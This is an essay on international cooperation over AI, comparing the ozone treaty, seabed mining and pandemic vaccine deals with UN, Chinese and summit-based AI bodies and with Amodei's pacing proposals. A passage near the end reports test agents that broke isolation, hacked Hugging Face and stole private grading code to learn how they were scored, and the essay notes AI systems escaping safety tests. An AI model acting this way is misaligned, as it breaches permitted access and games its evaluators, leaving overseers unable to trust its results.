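The trade ban alone might not have persuaded poor countries to join, since they had done little to cause the problem and had more urgent uses for their money. Suppose the tenth country in the example values the benefit of its own phase-out at only 0.2, and its trade with members is worth 2 in total. Joining costs it 3 but brings it only 2.2, so it is still better off outside by 0.8. If the other nine together pay it 1, it gains by joining, and they still come out well ahead because its membership is worth 9 to them. Without the trade ban, they would have to pay it more than 2.8.

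China and India held out for help of this kind. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, and rich countries promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund by July 2007, according to Barrett. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* puts the fund's budget for 2021–2023 at $540 million, of which $475 million was new money. The budget for 2024–2026 rose to $965 million, but much of this was carried over from the previous period, and new contributions were $175.2 million a year (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*). These are very small sums for a fund that helped change refrigeration and other industries across the developing world.

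The fund also supervised how agencies spent its money. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes how the fund's committee of 14 countries rejected every work programme at its third meeting because the agencies' plans were confusing and overlapped. The agencies coordinated better afterwards.

DeSombre also points to an unusual rule that let members tighten the treaty as the science advanced. Two-thirds of the members, including a majority of the rich members and a majority of the poor ones, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers. The change binds all members six months later, even those who voted against it. Members used this rule to replace the 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996 for developed countries. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to keep lowering its limit on training runs.

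### How much of the success was luck

The trade ban and the fund worked under unusually favourable conditions. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the ozone treaty succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change achieved so little partly because the United States judged its own interests differently in each case. In the table's terms, the benefit to the largest country, the United States, of phasing out its own CFCs was greater than the cost even if it acted alone, so it had no reason to free ride.

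American companies came to support the treaty as well, because they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. DuPont and other CFC makers were also well placed to sell the substitutes that would be needed once the treaty ended the market for CFCs.

These advantages make it hard to tell how much the trade ban achieved by itself. Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions significantly helped attract members. Barrett agrees that they mattered, but thinks a similar ban would be much harder to apply to climate change, because nearly everything a country exports takes some energy to make.

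The Kyoto Protocol had no credible penalty for countries that exceeded their emissions limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But it could demand a generous limit for that next period before agreeing to join, so the penalty might not force it to cut any further. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30 percent above its target.

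Barrett's test for a treaty is that countries must join it, comply with it and change their behaviour substantially because of it. Meeting two of these conditions is easy. If negotiators add severe penalties, governments may insist on weaker rules to avoid being penalised. An AI treaty with nearly 200 members could therefore be less successful than it looked, if countries had joined because it required very little of them.

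### The deep seabed

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals lie on the ocean floor outside any country's waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 made these minerals "the common heritage of mankind", which no state may claim. A company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. The Authority is supposed to share the proceeds among countries, with particular attention to poor ones.

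Under the original terms, a company had to offer the authority two sites of equal value and let it keep one, and could be required to sell its mining technology to the authority's own mining business. President Reagan refused to sign, and other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994 governments revised the terms. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention, even though the United States won most of what it wanted.

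The authority plans to charge miners a royalty, but its members still haven't agreed on the rules for commercial mining, so no country has received anything. Each country's share may be modest. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 5 percent royalty, the authority would collect $50 million a year. Divided equally among about 170 members, that would be roughly $300,000 each.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit. Its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already had exploration rights from the authority, but the company couldn't start commercial production without mining rules. In November 2026 the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning (Marine Technology News'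 *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

Critics such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, object that this route lets companies bypass the UN's protections. The US government responds that a convention it never joined can't take away its right to mine the high seas. Conservation groups made a narrower objection in a lawsuit filed in September, which alleged that the US agency certified the company's exploration application without publishing the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Several other applications are pending.

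The authority mainly attracts mining companies by offering a secure right to a site that other countries recognise. An American permit may be nearly as good if investors and buyers accept it. The convention bars its members from recognising rights to minerals mined outside its rules, but it has no explicit trade ban like the ozone treaty's. Mining outside the convention would be much less attractive if members refused to process or buy the metal, but they would have to agree on that refusal after the mining company had found its customers.

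### Covid vaccines and flu viruses

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and distribute them fairly. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, starting with enough for a fifth of each country's population. But rich countries had made their own deals with manufacturers, which gave them priority. In March 2021 India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, held back exports to deal with its own outbreak.

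COVAX delivered fewer than a billion doses by the end of 2021, when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. It had delivered nearly 2 billion by the time it closed in 2023, and many people would have waited longer without it. But it had no benefit to withhold from governments that bought their own doses, and most of its funding arrived after the richest buyers had placed their orders.

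Poor countries had more leverage over influenza. Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which countries used to send freely to laboratories that WHO coordinates. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

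Under the framework, a vaccine maker that receives the viruses signs a contract before any pandemic starts. It can, for example, promise to donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces the doses, or to reserve at least 10 percent at an affordable price. Manufacturers also contribute a total of about $28 million a year, equal to half the running cost of the laboratory network. This money pays for laboratories and preparations before the next pandemic.

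Reserving a share of production as it leaves the factory matters because early doses save the most lives. If a company makes 50 million doses a month, a 10 percent donation gives WHO 5 million in the first month. COVAX had to wait for leftover doses. But no influenza pandemic has tested these contracts, and a government could still stop a factory on its territory from exporting.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

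WHO's members tried to extend this bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Developing countries had worried about handing over pathogens and then being cut off from the vaccines, The Peninsula reports. They asked for and got a fixed share of production. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and offer the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. Article 12 leaves most of the details to an annex, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025).

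Governments are still negotiating the annex, and they can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish it (WHO, 2026). It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to MyJoyOnline. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing plans:

- African countries want the countries that provide pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early.
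- The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to get access.

Both plans include binding contracts, but governments disagree about when the obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms at the earliest stages of research could slow that research, burden small companies and lead users to get samples elsewhere. Talks in September 2026 brought the sides closer but did not produce a consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November they again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

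Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks access to virus samples is the wrong thing for developing countries to bargain with. A company refused a sample by one country can often get it from another, and proving which sample led to which vaccine may be impossible. Restrictions also hinder scientists who need to work together quickly. Love would instead require manufacturers to share a vaccine in order to get permission to sell it.

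This would be easier to enforce, because a company can't hide a product it wants to sell. But the most valuable markets are mostly in rich countries, whose governments would have to impose the condition on their own companies. The largest of those markets, the United States, may not be covered, because it left WHO in January 2026.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Four things seem to have helped these regimes: agreeing before there were benefits to divide, having something to withhold from non-members, paying early, and including the strongest states. Only the ozone treaty had all four in full.

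| Regime | Agreement before the prize existed | What outsiders stood to lose | When money arrived | Strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, before substitutes were ready | Trade in CFCs and some products | From 1991, as poor countries prepared to cut | United States pushed for it |
| Deep seabed | Yes | A mining right that members recognise | None so far | United States outside |
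| COVAX | No, rich states had bought ahead | Very little | Too late for the first doses | Most took part but also bought separately |
| Influenza framework | Yes | Easy access to new viruses | Every year, before a pandemic | United States agreed to it in 2011 |

The seabed convention shows that early agreement is not enough on its own. Governments settled who owned the minerals decades before anyone could mine them profitably, but the rule is now under threat because the strongest state stayed out of the convention and can offer companies a way to mine outside it.

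AI only partly meets the condition of early agreement. Nobody has yet earned the profits that superintelligence might bring, but the likely winners can already tell who they are, which is also a problem for the Windfall Clause. Developers could still make a more modest commitment now, modeled on the influenza contracts, by reserving a fixed percentage of their computing for health services and schools in poorer countries from the day they release a new model. Those countries would then not have to wait, as they did for vaccines, until richer customers had bought all they wanted.

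Access to chips would give most countries a reason to join, but it is harder to find something to withhold from the United States. Following Love's argument, a large group of countries could withhold the right to sell, allowing AI companies into their markets only if the companies contributed to a common fund or followed common safety rules. A small country that tried this alone would probably lose access to the companies' products. The condition would also do little about free open-weight models.

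A ban on importing AI from countries outside an agreement would have some of the same credibility as the ban on CFCs, because countries that had slowed their own developers wouldn't want to lose business to a rival that hadn't. But CFC substitutes worked well enough that members gave up little by refusing imports, whereas they could lose a great deal by refusing the world's best AI. The further ahead the outsider got, the more members would lose by keeping the ban, and the more tempted they would be to drop it.

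Early money is the condition most clearly missing for AI, and the one governments could most easily meet. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI has no money yet. The ozone fund started with less than $100 million a year. An AI fund of that size couldn't compensate poor countries for lost jobs on a large scale, but it could at least show them that they would receive money under an agreement before they had to give anything up.

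The strongest states are the main obstacle. The United States supported the ozone treaty because cutting CFCs was worth the cost even if no other country did so. Neither the United States nor China has judged that slowing its own AI development unilaterally would be worthwhile. Trade penalties can't easily make up for this. In the ten-country example, the ban starts to work only after several countries have joined for other reasons. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, some of the world's leading developers would be free to carry on.

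## International bodies that exist for AI

Neither the United States nor China has been willing to slow AI development alone, but governments have set up several international bodies for AI. Such a body can share knowledge about AI, access to it, a say in the rules, or control over what companies build. Governments give up the least by sharing knowledge, so most of the existing bodies do that, and none of them can inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

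### The UN's panel of scientists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments. Developing countries and the European Union both welcomed the resolution. According to a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025), Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed fair access to AI and a full part in shaping the rules, while Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed shared knowledge and help for countries with less expertise.

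The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. Their annual report may inform governments' policies but not prescribe any, and it may not cover military AI. The military exclusion is a serious limit because the case for racing to lead in AI rests mostly on military power. Governments can learn from the panel how fast AI is improving, but not whether a lead would let one state dominate the others.

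The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, but it was approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts, because members don't represent their governments. It can't require companies to give it information, though. The best evidence about frontier AI is inside a few American firms, and US opposition makes it harder for the panel to get that evidence.

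UN staff support the panel within the organisation's existing budget. The panel finished its first report in time for the governments' meeting in July 2026.

### A forum for every government

That meeting was the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments had agreed to create in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* describes its task as open and inclusive discussion of subjects such as safe AI and the gaps between countries. The United Nations appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs.

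The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Many of those countries have few other forums where they can discuss AI.

Two days is too short for so many governments to negotiate much. If each delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours for the first part of the governments' session and one hour for the scientific panel to present its report.

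The co-chairs published an 18-page summary of the discussion on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas. One was that AI could do a great deal for development if countries built the capacity to use it as well as getting access to it. Another was that gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so it doesn't commit any government to closing those gaps.

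The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the protection of children as a recurring theme. According to the paper, the forum's main weakness is that including everybody, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". Before the first session, two researchers at the centre, a research institute at New York University, had argued that the UN must lead on global AI governance (Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

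Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are more hopeful, calling the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other channels for cooperation are closing. They have a point, since a forum that already includes nearly everyone could be useful in a crisis, when there would be no time to build one.

The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs will try to reach common understandings on what to govern first. If the length of the tasks that AI models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow nearly sevenfold between the two sessions.

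The Dialogue has no money to give out, though the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI could change that. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own organisation alongside the UN's. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)).

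Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The United States is not one of them, and of the signatories named here, only China has a leading AI company.

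The agreement sets up an independent organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes three areas of work:

- helping developing countries to use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects
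- supporting the UN's role in governing AI

According to the same report, members remain free to work with countries outside the organisation, and membership brings no "unnecessary" limits on their own AI development. These assurances make it easy to join, but they also mean that WAICO can't serve as an IAEA for AI and that China's developers can carry on as before.

On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first member to do so. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said Beijing was still working to get the organisation running, so it is too early to expect results.

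The most definite benefit on offer comes from the Chinese government itself. President Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, or 1,000 a year. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. A small country's civil service could learn a good deal from 27 well-trained people a year, but they would make little difference in a country the size of Indonesia.

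### Benefits and influence

China presents WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who said it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. But both were guests at a Chinese conference, and Kazakhstan is a founding member.

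The US government is suspicious of Chinese influence in such bodies. Its 2025 AI plan includes a section on countering that influence, and warns that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Critics have some obvious grounds for the same worry about WAICO. China proposed it, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI. A service that matches countries needing AI with countries supplying it will probably bring Chinese companies many customers. Officials who learn on Chinese systems may also keep buying them and come to prefer China's technical standards.

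These benefits can still be real. The United States also wanted influence when it shared its satellites through Intelsat, and developing countries still got telephone links. The American AI plan offers other countries technology for much the same reason. A government in Togo or Laos may reasonably take training from one power and chips from the other, as long as neither makes it choose between them.

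How much WAICO's members come to rely on China will depend on what China supplies and how the organisation is run. Open-weight models give China little hold over a country that has already downloaded them, but a data centre that needs Chinese parts and engineers would give it more. Members would also be less dependent if they had a real say in the organisation's budget and in who runs it. If they had equal votes, as CERN's members do, China would have one vote in 38, and its influence would have to come from its money, staff and technology.

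WAICO also gives China a group of friendly governments when AI comes up at the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the wider pattern in its title. While China builds organisations and the US opposes them, smaller countries may end up with Chinese rules by default.

### Safety institutes that test models together

Britain, the United States and several other countries have government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine countries and the EU linked their institutes or equivalent offices in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member.

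The network's most useful work has been on how to measure AI. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. An international rule might depend on those results. For example, an agreement might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a hacking test. If one institute gave a model 48 percent and another gave it 53, its developer would prefer the lower score, which would avoid the safeguards. Later exercises covered agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and can fail at any of them.

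Each government pays for its own institute, so their resources vary widely. Britain's grew out of a task force that began with £100 million. At their first meeting, the members announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but the network has no large fund of its own. It also cannot make companies cooperate. Developers mostly give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, and one that disliked the findings could withdraw it.

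The network has survived a change of American policy, partly by changing its name. In 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute. At the end of that year the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation". American officials who reject global governance can evidently accept shared measurement, so the network is a good place to develop the tests an inspection agreement would need, though its members would have to find a way to include China.

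### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The network grew out of a series of AI summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts review the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The UN's panel now covers many of the same topics and has the support of more countries.

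At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. They also said they wouldn't develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. This was the most specific promise to come out of the summits, but each company chose its own limits and no outside body could enforce them.

Attention then moved from the dangers of AI to investment. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive AI that about 60 countries supported. France and its partners launched a foundation for AI in the public interest with $400 million, much more than the UN has raised. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary projects to spread AI's benefits.

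The number of countries signing the summit declarations has roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, while signatories have been asked to do less. Barrett warned of the same pattern in treaties. The summits have still been worth holding because they produced a shared scientific report and a network of institutes, and led companies to write down safety policies that outsiders could criticise.

Other groups of rich countries have written voluntary rules. The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes companies' voluntary reports on how they follow it.

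### A call for mandatory testing

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for something stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that Norway's prime minister headed the list of signatories, which also included the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The signatories said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and broken into real-world systems.

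The leaders asked for three things. Companies should have to test a model before launching it, and should give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and call governments together when AI's abilities crossed agreed thresholds.

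Such a body would be much like the Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues described in 2023. Governments would share rules through it, and they would also share some control if they could block a release at one of the thresholds. But the leaders only asked UN members to "consider" it, and didn't say in their statement who would pay for it.

The request for testing before launch doesn't cover every risk. AI systems that escape from a safety test do damage before launch, and a company could use a dangerous model for its own research without ever releasing it. Rules would therefore have to cover how companies train, test and use models internally. The proposed outside experts could help if companies gave them access early enough.

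The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. Without the first two, the signatories don't govern the leading AI companies, but they do have some influence over them. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the EU is too large a market for most AI companies to give up. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules across the EU, so they apply in France even though its government didn't sign.

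The signatories could go further and jointly ban the sale of models that no approved institute has tested. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the Commission already belong to the network of institutes, which could design the tests. But the American and British institutes are among those that work most closely with leading developers, and their governments did not join the call. The ban would also not cover open-weight models that are given away for free.

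### Britain's plan and American opposition

In the same week as the call, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The proposal is called the Manchester Compact. Staying out of the 21-country call may make it easier for Britain to broker an agreement, but it also left the call without one of the governments most experienced in AI safety.

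The G20 has one clear advantage over the group of 21, which is that all six of the absent powers belong to it, including the United States and China. Its members have also agreed on AI before, endorsing a set of broad principles in 2019. But the G20 has no permanent staff, its declarations aren't binding, and it works by consensus. If each of its 21 members, which include the EU and the African Union, had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 34 percent.

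The United States seems unlikely to support a new international body for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

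There are respectable reasons for this position. An international body might take years to agree on tests for models that are out of date in months, give rival governments a say over American companies, or let them learn the companies' secrets. These are reasons to design a body carefully and limit what it can see, but they don't show that each government can manage AI alone, since a model that one country fails to test can do harm in another.

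The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 will be the first real test of American opposition. Leaders will meet at Trump National Doral, a resort that the president's family owns, and local experts expect AI to be a major topic (Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). But *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources* (Patrick (2026)) reports that the United States has cut back the G20's agenda and sees the summit mainly as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet. Their talks could matter more for the AI race than any G20 declaration, but the other members wouldn't take part.

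If Washington persuades the leaders in Miami to rule out new oversight bodies, Burnham will have to start 2027 by trying to reverse a position his own government has just accepted. A vaguer declaration would let him begin with common tests and prompt reporting of serious incidents, which existing institutes could handle. Those are also the parts of the September call that require governments to give up the least.

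No existing body shares control over frontier AI, and of the proposals only the 21-country call suggests how one might.

| Body or proposal | Members | Powers | Money | Results by early December 2026 | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports on non-military AI | The UN's existing budget | First annual report | Knowledge |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; 163 sent delegations | Discussion only | No fund to distribute | One session and a summary by the co-chairs | A voice in debates about rules |
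| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries, including China and Russia | Training, matching suppliers with users, policy exchange | China separately offers 5,000 training places | Agreement signed; China has ratified it | Access and skills |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint testing, with companies' consent | Each government funds its own institute | Shared testing methods | Knowledge |
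| AI summits | From 28 countries and the EU in 2023 to more than 80 countries in 2026 | Voluntary declarations | Hosts' budgets; a $400 million foundation from Paris | Company safety promises; a scientific report | Knowledge and voluntary rules |
| 21-country call | 21 countries and the European Commission | None yet; a new body might set standards and check compliance | None yet | A joint statement | Would share rules and perhaps some control |
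| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Still to be negotiated | None yet | A British plan for 2027 | Would probably share rules |

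## Slowing the race in stages: companies, allies, the United States and China

No international body can limit what AI companies build, so any slowdown in the next few years would have to begin with the companies and governments that are racing. They don't trust one another, and, as in a stag hunt, each will hold back only if it expects the others to. They could start with small promises, check that everyone has kept them, and then agree to more, as in Brundage's plan for merging companies.

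Suppose a company is 60 percent sure that its rival intends to keep a deal, and thinks a dishonest rival would break each small promise half the time. After the rival has kept three promises in a row, the company should be about 92 percent sure. In the earlier example with an 11 percent chance of ruin, each side needed to be about 90 percent sure to pause, so this is just enough. But a patient cheat would keep every small promise and break the first large one, so the checks have to get stronger as the promises get bigger.

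### The July incident and Amodei's plan

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

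Although nobody was hurt and the damage was small, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He says milder ones have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. His other reason for slowing down is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors.

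Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What the parties promise | Who checks | What a cheat gains |
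|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Outside experts get roughly the access that employees have | The evaluators, as long as the company lets them in | Secrecy, but little extra speed |
| Coordination within democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Evaluators, and regulators if there is a law | Customers, and a lead over companies that waited |
| Agreement with rival states | Still open; it could include limits on training | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage |

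Cheating pays more at each step, and is also harder to detect.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. By 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company had begun working with evaluators whose job is to check that it follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

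In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw an evaluator's invitation whenever it likes. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned similar salaries, the money would probably have to come from Anthropic's own backers.

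METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports both sides. It used evidence that outsiders could not have collected themselves, but Anthropic decided how much of it they saw. Evaluators would be a much stronger check if they could publish a warning without the company's permission and if a regulator could act on it.

The first step has already spread beyond Anthropic, at least on paper. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the steps it recommends are similar to his. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments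 binding (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)). While they remain voluntary, a company that breaks them risks little more than embarrassment.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. The government could block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. Under the most unusual provision, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones.

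Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself, with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

A 14-day wait delays a company by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the work they do in those 14 days would have taken 9.3 days with it, so they lose 4.7 days. Over six generations of models, that adds up to four weeks. A 90-day wait would delay a company by 30 days per generation, and a company that secretly ignored the rule would gain roughly that much each time.

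*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians from very wide ranges and assume that companies would apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
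|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Critics who want AI development to stop find the 14-day wait absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. The criticism is fair if the wait is meant to gain time. The wait makes more sense as the first in a series of promises, because evaluators can check it and Anthropic loses little if its rivals don't follow. Lifland also sees some value in the practice. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment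 and can end it at any time.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

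How much an agreement between AI companies limits competition depends on what they agree to do. Developers can share a test for hacking skills and still compete on everything else, but if they promise to release nothing before March, they stop competing for a while, even if their reasons are good. A broad antitrust exemption would also be risky for customers, because companies allowed to discuss a common pace could also discuss prices. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

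Companies can avoid the problem by slowing down separately, as Anthropic has. OpenAI also promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so the promise would be easy to escape.

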